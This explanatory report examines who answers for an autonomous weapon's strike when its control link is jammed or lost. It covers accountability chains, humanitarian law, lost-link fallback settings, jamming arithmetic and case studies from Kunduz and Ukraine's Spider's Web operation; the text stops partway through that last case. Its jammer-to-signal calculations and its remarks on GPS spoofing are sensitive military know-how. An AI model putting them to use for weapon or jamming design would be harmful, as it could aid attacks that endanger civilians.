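# Who answers for an autonomous weapon when communications fail

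## What is an accountability chain, and what does it need to hold?

An accountability chain is the sequence of people and decisions through which investigators can trace an attack to those who must answer for it. It typically runs from the government that sets the rules, through the people who build, test and approve a weapon, to the commander who orders its use and the operator who launches it. It is wider than a chain of command because it includes engineers and lawyers who never give an order. The last part is fairly simple for a remotely operated weapon, because someone watches a screen and can call off the attack. That person depends on a control link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries orders to the weapon and returns its video and status. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, so it can continue when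 the link fails. Who then answers for what it hits is a question of law and ethics, and partly of engineering.

### One mission and the people behind it

In an imagined case, a commander has a report of enemy military vehicles in a stretch of countryside, marks the area on a map and approves an attack there within the next hour. An operator launches a drone that carries explosives, a camera and software for recognising military vehicles. For twenty minutes the operator watches the drone's video and can recall it. Then jamming cuts the link. The drone keeps searching, and ten minutes later it strikes a truck inside the marked area.

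| Who | What they decided | What they knew | What they could change once the link dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Whether its forces may use such drones, and under what rules | The general risks, and nothing about this flight | The rules for later missions |
| Weapon reviewers | That the drone was lawful and reliable enough to field | Test results, and the conditions the tests covered | Their approval of the drone type, afterwards |
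| Developers | What the software treats as a military vehicle, and what the drone does without a link | How often the software erred in testing | The next version of the software |
| Commander | That these targets, in this area, for this hour, justified an attack | The report on the vehicles, and a briefing on the drone's limits | Plans for any drone still on the ground |
| Operator | To launch and, for twenty minutes, to let the flight go on | What the video showed up to the jamming | Nothing, unless the link came back |

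None of the people in the table chose the truck as a target. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats this as a basic feature of autonomous weapons. The software attacks when its surroundings match a target profile, a general description that people wrote earlier, and several people set the parameters at different times between design and activation. At activation the user, which in the study means everyone who plans, decides on or carries out the attack, may not know which object the weapon will hit, or exactly where and when. After an unlawful strike, it may therefore be hard to establish where in the chain someone went wrong and how one person's failure connects to another's.

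In the United States, many people are involved in approving and using an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires many autonomous weapons to be approved by three senior officials before formal development and again by three before fielding. Two officials, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part in both reviews. Lawyers review the weapon and test officials assess it. The military services certify that operators have been trained, and the regional and functional commanders must use the weapon in the way its approval allows. Some categories of weapon are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in urgent cases. Other states have their own legal reviews. Australia's defence policy, as quoted in an article in The Cove, the Australian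 Army's professional forum, traces its review to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a legal review of new weapons.

All this checking happens far from the commander who relies on it. The article in The Cove describes an officer with ninety seconds to approve a strike recommended by an AI system that the officer "neither built nor reviewed". There, a person still authorises each strike, but the commander in the drone mission depends on the vehicle-recognition software in much the same way. The report about the vehicles may itself have come from software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, the chain also includes whoever built and maintained the system that produced the report.

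### What it means to answer for an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight armed conflicts, sets the standard for all these people's conduct. Three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, says in a summary of the treaty debate that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, though states have not agreed on a dedicated protocol.

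Suppose now that the truck belonged to a farmer. People will say that someone is "responsible", and they may mean any of four things.

Technical attribution is the narrowest. It identifies which component or person caused an event. An engineer might establish that the software mistook a water tank on the truck for a rocket launcher. That would explain the strike but leave open whether anyone did wrong.

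Legal liability means that a court or another legal process can impose consequences for the act. Bo and colleagues distinguish state responsibility from individual criminal liability. A state is responsible when conduct breaches one of its international obligations and the law attributes that conduct to the state. The general rules do not require damage or fault by the state's agent, although a particular obligation may. Criminal liability for a war crime is personal and covers only serious violations. It would apply to someone who used the weapon intending to hit civilians, or knowing that it would cause excessive civilian harm. Lawyers dispute whether recklessness is enough. The state could therefore be responsible for the farmer's death even if no individual had committed a crime. Under the rule of command responsibility, superiors may also be liable when they fail to prevent or punish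 their subordinates' crimes.

Moral responsibility depends on whether blame is fair. A commander who knew that the software did badly with farm vehicles, and sent the drone into farmland anyway, deserves blame even if a prosecutor cannot prove a crime. A harder case is a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

Accountability, the broadest of the four, means having to explain a decision and face consequences for it, such as an inquiry, a lost command or a lost election. A defence minister can be accountable for the rules that let the drone fly without being to blame for what happened to the truck.

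The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has agreed, in guiding principles that Bo and colleagues quote, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" and that the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. Bo and colleagues find it still unclear what such a chain looks like for an autonomous weapon. They also point out that legal responsibility is both forward-looking and backward-looking. The law prescribes what people must do before and during an attack, and afterwards it assigns responsibility for what happened. Diplomats have spent most of their time on the forward-looking duties.

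### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and the loop

States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, presents this as a critical gap now that the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons. Still, the working definitions are similar. Bo and colleagues define autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The Department of Defense defines them as weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the word "human" had been dropped. The change seems to make little difference, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The White House's *National Security Presidential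 Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's current title for the defence secretary) 90 days to issue an update, so the wording may soon change. The definitions used here are those of January 2023.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. According to the Department of Defense, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a general class of target, or even a particular model of tank, does not. The drone in the imagined mission could therefore be autonomous or semi-autonomous with the same hardware. If the operator sends it after "military vehicles in this area", it is autonomous, but if the operator sends it after the six trucks that a scout saw at the crossroads, it may be semi-autonomous, provided that the operator has good reason to expect those trucks, and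 nothing else, in front of the camera when the search begins. The directive makes the same allowance for "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target after launch. Their users rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker will find only what the operator chose, though this becomes less likely over time as vehicles move.

Neither definition depends on how technically sophisticated the machine is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the US categories are based instead on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, as A News points out, and many military drones leave every targeting decision to a person.

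The other common vocabulary places a human in, on or out of "the loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack and attacking. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, sets out the usual meanings:

- **In the loop:** the system applies force only with human authorisation.
- **On the loop:** the system selects and attacks without asking, while a person supervises and can override it.
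- **Out of the loop:** it attacks without authorisation, supervision or intervention.

The piece describes two Ukrainian systems. Avengers identifies enemy equipment in drone and camera footage, and people validate what it finds. Octopus, an interceptor drone, is designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without approval for each intercept, because approvals would come too late in a mass attack.

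The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to human-supervised ones and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. These pairings are useful, but "in the loop" means only that a person made a decision before the attack, whether or not anyone can stop it. A fire-and-forget missile counts as "in the loop" because a person selected its target, even if nobody can call it back after launch.

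"On the loop" does imply that, but whether it holds depends on the communications link as well as the weapon. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails. The same glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. An air-defence crew sitting beside its launcher can still reach a switch when the radios go dead, but the drone's operator is many kilometres away and has only the radio. When the link dropped, the drone's software and official category stayed the same, but it no longer had a supervisor, so it was on the loop for twenty minutes and out of the loop for ten. Read strictly, the definition fits such a drone badly, because the failure that calls for intervention also prevents it. One could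 answer that the definition concerns what designers intended, but that does little to help the farmer.

Under supervised autonomy, jamming leaves the weapon able to attack after its human supervisor has lost the ability to stop it. The other two arrangements behave differently. A missile whose operator has already selected its target does not need a link. A weapon that needs permission before each shot cannot receive it, so it should hold fire unless its fallback behaviour (what its makers programmed it to do when the link fails) is to attack.

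American planning also appears to be heading in this direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised targeting doctrine that sets out an expected move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be accurate in practice, but there is no such rule for autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and world leaders keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that Directive 3000.09 has never contained. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains need not involve manual control of the weapon.

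### Three things the chain needs

To hold, an accountability chain needs a valid authorisation, a means to intervene and a record. The division is this report's own, and it is useful because link loss, the failure of a control link that was meant to work, affects each of the three in a different way. It is not a legal test, and a court would frame its questions differently.

An authorisation is a person's decision to permit an attack within limits of time, area and target. It is valid if that person had the power to give it and knew enough about the weapon and the situation to judge, and if the attack stayed within the limits. An authorisation remains in force when the link is lost, but it can go out of date. Bo and colleagues observe that with autonomous weapons, people can make parts of the decision to use force further in advance than with older ones, based on assumptions about conditions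 at the time of the attack. In the imagined mission, the strike came half an hour into an hour's approval and inside the marked area, so the approval was still formally valid. But the enemy column may have driven off just after the jamming began, and the farmer may have turned in from a side road. With a working link, the commander could have narrowed or withdrawn the approval.

When communications fail, the operator immediately loses the means to intervene. How much that matters depends on how real the operator's control was beforehand. The Cipher Brief article reports that Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 70 an hour around the clock, and asks when human validation at that rate becomes a fiction. It concludes that accountability has to come from the design of the whole process, because it cannot rest on an operator's final click under fire. That is reasonable,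 though the drone's operator had only one flight to watch and could have made a difference.

Losing the means to intervene does not by itself break the chain. A gun crew cannot call back an artillery shell, but the officer who ordered the shot still answers for it, because the officer chose where the shell would land and it lands soon afterwards. The drone, by contrast, spent ten minutes looking for something to hit. If users build or launch a weapon without a control link, or cut the link on purpose, the weapon is closer to the shell in one respect, because everyone knows from the start that no one will be able to stop it and can set the limits accordingly. Unplanned link loss is harder to deal with. If the commander approved a wide area and a full hour because an operator would be watching, the approval still stands after jamming cuts the link, even though one of the reasons for it is gone.

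Part of the record may be lost. The written approval, the mission settings, the software version and the first twenty minutes of video are stored on the ground. The last ten minutes of video, and the record of how the software classified what the camera saw, were stored only on the drone, which has blown itself up. Bo and colleagues expect digital logs to help investigators trace conduct back to people and the opacity of AI systems to hinder them, but add that the practical effect is not well understood. An inquiry into this mission could probably show who authorised the attack and on what information, but it might never establish why the drone selected the truck.

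## What happens to a weapon when its link is jammed or lost?

In the imagined mission, the drone's link worked perfectly for twenty minutes and then went dead. Real links often fail only partially, slowing down, dropping the picture or working in only one direction. An operator who can watch a strike but can't stop it is in a different position from one who can do neither. What the weapon does next depends on settings somebody chose before the flight.

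### What the link carries and how it fails

A control link has an uplink, which carries commands, and a downlink, which carries video and status data. Satellite navigation is separate from both. GPS satellites broadcast continuously and the weapon only receives their signals, so it can lose either GPS or the control link while the other still works.

The mildest fault is delay. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, reports delays of two to three seconds for pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft steered through an onboard camera. A truck at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time. Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that people also need time to notice a failure and work out what to do. He treats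 the gap between a failure and its correction as a key element of risk, because the weapon can go on doing damage until someone corrects the failure. Frozen or broken video lengthens that gap, since the operator may be looking at an out-of-date image.

A link can fail in one direction and not the other because jamming works on receivers. A jammer beside the target floods the drone's receiver with noise, but the operator's video receiver is kilometres away and may still get a clear picture. The operator then has a good record of the strike but no way to call it off. If the video fails and commands still get through, the operator can recall the drone but has to decide whether to do so without seeing the target.

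Both streams can also fail together without enemy action. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and a drone that flies behind them is beyond the radio horizon. Satellite links can fail too. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian account of a Business Insider interview, quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment. He says that steep dives and hard manoeuvres sometimes break the Starlink connection on strike drones such as the Hornet, because the antenna loses the satellite. Attacks often end in a steep dive. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) describes Starlink disruptions as a threat to Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones.

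An army's jamming can also cut the links to its own drones. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, says that forces often have to coordinate their jamming down to the level of a single platoon, and that those who don't will harm their own side. So an inquiry into a bad strike might find that the drone's own army cut its link. The accountability chain would then include an electronic-warfare officer, who was not on the list of people behind the imagined mission.

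False signals are harder to spot than noise because the equipment appears to work normally. In spoofing, an enemy transmits counterfeit signals that a receiver accepts as genuine. If the signals imitate GPS, the drone's software calculates the wrong position. The drone could then attack outside the area the commander authorised while its log wrongly shows it inside. An enemy could also send counterfeit commands, although encryption and authentication make these much harder to produce. According to an article in War on the Rocks, anyone can spend a few dozen dollars to buy or build a device that disrupts GPS.

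Loss of satellite navigation alone raises a similar problem, because a weapon can keep to an authorised area only as reliably as it can determine its position. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* gives Ukrainian military data on GMLRS, an American-made guided rocket that combines satellite and inertial navigation. The share of successful hits fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to around 30% in 2023–2024, and often to about 8% in 2025. Russian interceptions account for part of the fall, so the figures don't measure jamming alone. Russia faces the same problem with its own weapons. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports a Ukrainian adviser's warning that Geran drones can now navigate using stored images of the terrain, which makes them less dependent on satellite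 signals.

Sometimes the operator switches the link off because transmitters give away positions. Watling describes drone teams as targets for this reason. Because the radio silence is deliberate, the drone's users can plan for it before launch.

### Why a small jammer can beat an operator

A jammer only has to be stronger than the operator's signal at the drone's antenna. In free space, with nothing in the way, radio power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter twice as far away delivers a quarter of the power. Engineers usually put the comparison in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB means ten times the power and 3 dB roughly doubles it. The textbook formula is:

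jammer-to-signal ratio (dB) = jammer power (dB) − operator power (dB) + 20 log10(operator distance ÷ jammer distance)

Both powers are radiated powers, so they include any boost from the antennas, and both distances run to the drone.

Suppose the operator transmits 1 watt from 10 km away and the jammer transmits 10 watts from 5 km away, with equal antennas. The jammer's tenfold power gives it a 10 dB advantage, and being at half the distance adds 20 log10(2), or about 6 dB. Its signal therefore reaches the drone about 16 dB stronger than the operator's, or about forty times as strong.

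A jammer's distance from the drone can matter far more than its power. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. If a 1-watt jammer, no stronger than the operator's transmitter, is 200 metres from the drone and the operator is 10 km away, the jammer's signal at the drone is 2,500 times as strong as the operator's (20 log10(50), or 34 dB). The uplink is therefore weakest relative to the noise in the last seconds of the approach, when an operator is most likely to see a reason to stop.

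Russia is trying the same idea in the air. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* reports that some Shahed-type attack drones now carry a rear-mounted jammer meant to suppress Ukrainian interceptor drones. A US analyst cited in the report says early results look mixed, though in theory the jammer should work very well because an interceptor closing from behind flies straight towards it and usually away from its own operator.

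The formula leaves out several factors. Terrain can block the jammer's signal, the operator's or both. If the operator's channel is unknown, the jammer has to spread its power over a wider band. The 10-watt jammer in the first example loses its 16 dB advantage if it covers a band forty times as wide as the operator's channel. Frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver switch channels together many times a second, forces the jammer to spread its power or chase each hop. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its older X2 drone struggled in Ukraine because it used static frequencies. Directional antennas also help, since they concentrate power towards the drone and can reject signals from other directions. Some receivers tolerate much more noise than others, so a 16 dB advantage for the jammer doesn't by itself mean that the link has failed.

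The same formula helps explain why a link can fail in only one direction. If the 10-watt jammer is 5 km beyond the drone, it is 15 km from the operator. If the drone sends its video at 1 watt, the jammer's advantage is 16 dB at the drone but only about 6.5 dB at the operator's antenna, and any hill between the jammer and the operator would reduce the latter further. The operator's commands are therefore likely to fail before the video does.

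### From missed signals to declared loss

Designs differ, but a typical lost-link sequence has four steps:

1. The operator's station sends short signals several times a second, even when the operator touches nothing. Some fail to arrive or arrive garbled, and the drone carries on with the last valid command.
2. A timer on board measures how long it has been since the last valid signal. Each new one resets the timer to zero.
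3. The timer reaches a limit that somebody set before the flight, perhaps three seconds. The software declares the link lost and, in a well-designed weapon, records the time and position.
4. The fallback behaviour starts.

The limit in the third step is a compromise, because if it is too short, every tree line sets off the fallback, and if it is too long, the drone keeps following an old order. At 90 km/h, the drone travels 125 metres in five seconds. Developers also have to decide whether the drone hands control straight back to the operator if the link returns, or waits for the operator to take it. If it waits, it might carry on with an attack that the operator could have stopped.

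The drone and the operator's station usually monitor the link separately, so one may detect a loss that the other does not. In a one-way loss, the drone may have detected the loss and started its fallback while the operator still has a good picture and assumes the controls work. The operator may only find out when a command has no effect.

Pilots can also act before the link fails. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system that CSIS describes, shows the pilot how strong the signal is compared with the noise. When jamming begins, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that fixes the drone's height, speed and direction so that it flies through the jammed zone and out the other side. CSIS calls this a fail-safe, but it mainly protects the drone and its mission, because nobody can steer the armed aircraft while the link is down.

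### What the weapon does next

There are five main fallbacks, and they leave the accountability chain in very different states.

| Fallback behaviour | Authorisation | Means to intervene | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold: circle or hover and wait | Stays in force but goes out of date | Comes back if the link does | Safe until the battery runs out |
| Return: fly home or to the last place with a signal | Goes unused | Often comes back on the way | Survives if the drone does |
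| Land where it is | Goes unused | Usually gone | Survives, perhaps in enemy hands |
| Continue to a target the operator chose | Covers that target, if nothing important has changed | None | The last moments exist only on board |
| Search for a new target | Covers only a type of target, an area and a time | None | The reason for the choice exists only on board |

Holding, returning and landing delay or end the attack, so nobody has to answer for a strike that no one could stop. But a drone that has lost GPS as well as its link may not find its way home, and an armed drone that lands in a field leaves explosives where a farmer could find them. Armies look for alternatives partly because an enemy with enough jammers could stop every attack if every drone turned back when its link failed.

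If a weapon loses its link and continues to a target that a person chose, most of the chain of responsibility stays intact. With the VGI-9, the pilot confirms a target and activates a lock, then the onboard system flies the final approach without further input. If the link holds, the pilot can still make small corrections. Another Ukrainian kit in the CSIS study locks on from about 1 km. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in 36 seconds, which leaves much less time for the authorisation to go out of date than the ten minutes in the imagined mission. Even in 36 seconds, soldiers beside the targeted vehicle may surrender, or the tracking software may switch from a military truck to a civilian one next to it. But a person selected the target and saw it shortly before impact, and the video up to the jamming will show what that person saw.

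The imagined drone searched for a new target, which makes the original authorisation matter far more. The company behind the kit that locks on from 1 km is working towards this capability. According to CSIS, the company's autopilot software lets users upload a mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone without communications. The kit's recognition software can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, which should help it avoid the civilian vehicles, but nobody would be watching to check.

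Scharre says that effective control of an autonomous system requires people to be able to predict what it will do and correct it when it does something else. After the link is lost, they can only predict. This favours having a drone continue to a target that a person has just chosen over having it search for one, because it is easier to predict where the drone will go.

If the fallback is to search, an enemy with a jammer can also decide when the weapon loses its supervisor, and may do this to many weapons at once. Scharre warns that a fault shared by weapons of the same type could make large numbers of them fail simultaneously. Jamming is well suited to triggering such a fault because every drone in the area loses its link at about the same moment and starts the same fallback. Twenty single-use drones could make twenty wrong strikes, even though each can strike only once. Whoever chose the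 fallback setting, perhaps at a desk a year earlier, made one of the most important decisions in the chain.

### Why a commander may never know that a recall arrived

Suppose two minutes after the jamming starts, the commander in the imagined mission hears that the enemy vehicles have left. The obvious step is to keep sending a recall. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that this can achieve only so much, and they usually explain the limit with a story about two generals.

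Two generals camp on opposite sides of a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if both attack, but either one attacking alone will lose. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may catch crossing the valley. The first general proposes attacking at dawn. She can't be sure that her message arrived, so she needs a reply before she commits her army. The second general replies, but he can't be sure that his reply arrived, and if it didn't, she will stay in camp. So he needs her to confirm that she received it, and then she needs to know that her confirmation arrived.

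No finite exchange of messages over an unreliable channel can make both sides certain that they agree. Suppose a plan guaranteed that two generals would both attack, using a fixed number of messages. The enemy might catch the last messenger, and the plan has to work even then, so both generals must attack whether or not the last message arrives. They can therefore leave it out. The same argument applies to each earlier message, until none are left and the generals are attacking without having communicated at all.

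A recall is slightly easier than a joint attack because the commander mainly needs to know that the drone received the message. An acknowledgement from the drone confirms this. If none arrives, the commander cannot tell whether the recall never reached the drone, the drone turned back but jamming blocked its acknowledgement, or the drone had already exploded.

An acknowledgement from the drone matters most when other people's safety depends on it. For example, an infantry unit may want to enter the marked area once the drone has turned back. Without an acknowledgement, the commander has to assume that the drone is still searching for targets there until its battery must have run out.

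Repeating the message helps when the signal fades briefly, such as when the drone passes behind a hill. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of getting through, the chance that ten attempts all fail is less than one in a thousand. Repetition helps much less against deliberate jamming, because the attempts don't fail independently. While the drone is within a strong jammer's range, the tenth attempt may be as hopeless as the first. Even failed attempts are useful, though, because the log will record when the commander tried to stop the attack.

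Timeouts solve more of the problem because they work without a message. Before launch, users can set the drone to stop searching unless it receives a fresh signal every two minutes. If the link then fails, the commander doesn't need to reach the drone to stop it. The commander can't tell which signal was the last to arrive, but the search will end no later than two minutes after the last one was sent, provided that the drone's clock and software work. This is the idea behind an expiring authorisation. A jammer can now end the attack, however, which is the same drawback that made armies look beyond holding, returning and landing.

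### How jamming has changed drones in Ukraine

Forces in Ukraine have responded to jamming mainly by replacing the radio link with a cable and by using onboard guidance for the last part of the attack.

The cable is an optical fibre, thinner than fishing line, that unwinds behind the drone as it flies and carries commands and video. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* traces its use at scale to August 2024, when Russia used it against Ukrainian supply routes in the Kursk region. The link cannot be jammed because it uses no radio signal. This is the better answer for accountability because the operator can see the target and break off the attack until the end, and the video reaches the ground.

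It is difficult to say how widely fibre-optic drones are used. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), published in January, a Ukrainian military analyst puts them at no more than 15% of all drones along the front, and a former defence minister is quoted as saying that the armed forces had received 352,000 of them since July 2025. In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that they made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Because the analyst's figure covers the whole front and Vivdych's covers a single force, the two don't show how much the overall share has grown. It is fairly clear, though, that use is increasing, and Russia is using more of them too. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Russian forces stepped up their use of cable-controlled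 Molniya drones in several areas in November.

A drone controlled by cable can still lose its link. Soldiers and manufacturers complained to Ukrainska Pravda of badly wound spools and fibre that doesn't unwind properly in flight. Watling notes that the enemy can also find and attack the pilot, even with no radio signal to trace. Verzun (2026) reports in *Ukraine to simplify use of fiber-optic drones on front line* that operators often carry three to five incompatible control stations to the front. A spool weighs more than a kilogram, and the typical range is 15 to 25 km. Some units reach 40 km or more, but a drone that has to fly 200 km can't use a cable.

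The alternative is onboard guidance. CSIS reports that it raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the systems. The gain also depends on the pilot. Highly skilled operators, according to the same study, already succeed 30 to 50% of the time without onboard guidance, so their gain would be much smaller.

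Ukrainian operators gave Watling a much less favourable view of onboard guidance. An experienced weapons officer told him that "my pilots would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed". The officer said that pixel lock, which follows a patch of the image, greatly reduces effectiveness except against certain targets. Watling lists air defence systems, enemy drones and jamming antennas, which have fairly regular outlines. The two accounts can be reconciled because CSIS is largely comparing onboard guidance with a link that keeps failing, while the officer is comparing it with a link that works. If both are right, good pilots switch to onboard guidance because jamming leaves them with nothing better, which is fairly strong evidence that jamming is a cause of autonomy.

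Jamming is one of several causes of the demand for autonomy. CSIS also lists the difficulty of flying FPV drones, the radio horizon and fast-moving targets, and Zhluktenko's interview mentions the hope that one operator could run several drones at once. Demand would be lower without jamming, but it would probably not disappear. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Use has since grown quickly. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* attributes the claim in its title to the defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator. Both promote the technology, and it is hard to tell from a tenfold rise what share of all strikes use AI. The ministry and Brave1 have also run trials in which a drone had to fly 2 km, find a moving armoured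 vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it.

Accounts differ on whether drones in Ukraine now choose their own targets when the link fails. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes them as increasingly able to do so when Russian jamming prevents direct control. But The Cipher Brief says that most autonomy there is used for terminal guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance, and that independent target selection is rare. Dnes.bg likewise describes a growing number of drones that continue to a target the operator has already marked. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert describes an operator guiding the drone to the right area, where it searches by itself once contact is lost. The expert warns that an error on a long flight could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

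Semafor and The Cipher Brief may both be right, since Semafor describes what the drones can do and The Cipher Brief describes what they mostly do. Software that recognises trucks well enough to help a pilot pick one could, in principle, also search for one on its own. The two kinds of strike may look identical from the ground, so an investigator would need the drone's settings, or the pilot's video from before the link failed, to tell whether a person had chosen the target.

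## What do the recorded cases show?

Outsiders have rarely had access to a drone's settings or video after a strike. Five attacks between 2015 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare, although the evidence for one is mostly what a manufacturer told journalists. The same five questions apply to each: whether the communications link was lost, deliberately cut or never fitted; who authorised what; what the weapon selected; what record survived; and who answered for the result.

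The cases below are grouped by whether communications were meant to work, because that determines what people could have planned for. In Kunduz and at the Russian airfields, communications that were meant to work failed. In Libya, near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, the weapons reportedly needed no link, had theirs switched off or never had one.

### Kunduz, 2015: a crew with half its communications

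In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship, a large aircraft that circles its target and fires from one side, attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The gunship was not autonomous, and people aimed and fired every shot. The case is still a useful baseline because it shows how failed communications affect a chain with people at every step, and because investigators could question those people afterwards.

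The aircraft left 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, so the crew had no normal briefing and no copy of the no-strike list, which included the hospital, according to a US statement published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2015). Those troops turned out not to need the gunship, and commanders diverted it to support American special forces in Kunduz. On the way, its electronics failed. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, said in remarks reported by The Muslim News that the crew could no longer transmit video or exchange e-mail and electronic messages. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) quotes the investigation's broader description, "an inability to receive updates from and transmit information to multiple command headquarters".

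Without a working data link, the crew could not download the no-strike list it had left behind, and headquarters could not see what the crew saw. But the crew could still talk by radio. Campbell told reporters in November 2015 that about a minute before firing, the crew gave its headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of its target building. Headquarters had the no-strike list but failed to notice that the coordinates matched the hospital's. The crew might have spotted the error itself with a working data link, but headquarters still had a chance to catch it.

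The crew had been looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized, a few hundred metres from the hospital. The aircraft had moved several miles from the city centre after a missile was fired at it. Its sensors were less accurate at that distance, so the crew relied instead on a spoken description of the building, which the hospital fitted.

The gunship fired 211 shells in 29 minutes. According to a summary memo by CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region, several US government representatives heard from about 2:19 a.m. that the hospital was under attack, but at first it was unclear who was firing. The message passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground realised the gunship was hitting the wrong building and stopped it at about 2:38. If the crew fired at a steady rate, nearly 140 of the 211 shells came in those 19 minutes.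 The commander had a working means to intervene throughout the attack but did not know there was a reason to use it.

This case is far better documented than any of the others. A team led by a major general completed U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) in November 2015, and CENTCOM published a redacted version the following April. But the report is the attacker's own account, and the victims dispute parts of the official version. CENTCOM reported at least 30 deaths in its memo, while Doctors Without Borders counts 42, including 14 of its staff. The organisation said the raids ended at about 3:15 a.m., more than half an hour later than the time the Americans gave. It asked for an independent inquiry but did not get one.

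According to *USA: Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime*, a news report archived by the UN refugee agency, the Pentagon disciplined 16 people and concluded that the strike was not a war crime. The measures included removal from command and letters of reprimand, but nobody faced criminal charges. The outcome is unsatisfying, but it isn't a responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense, because the investigators identified people who had made mistakes and said what the mistakes were. They found fault spread thinly across a planning staff, a headquarters, a ground force and an aircrew.

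The electronics were only partly to blame for the hospital strike. Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There’s More To The Story* (2016) points out that the crew became disoriented, ignored the rules of engagement and did not heed a warning. It adds that almost the only changes afterwards were that US forces would load no-strike coordinates into aircraft systems before take-off and update some rules of engagement. Loading the coordinates in advance is sensible, though it protects only places already on the no-strike list. It matters even more for an autonomous weapon, which has no voice radio to fall back on and nobody aboard who might doubt the target.

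### Russian airfields, 2025: link loss that the planners expected

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia in an operation it called Spider's Web. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) hid 117 small drones in lorries, had the lorries driven close to the bases and launched the drones by remote control. Pilots controlled them through Russian mobile phone networks. Three days later, the SBU said that some of the drones had lost their signal and used AI to continue along a preplanned route, and that their warheads went off automatically when the drones reached the designated target.

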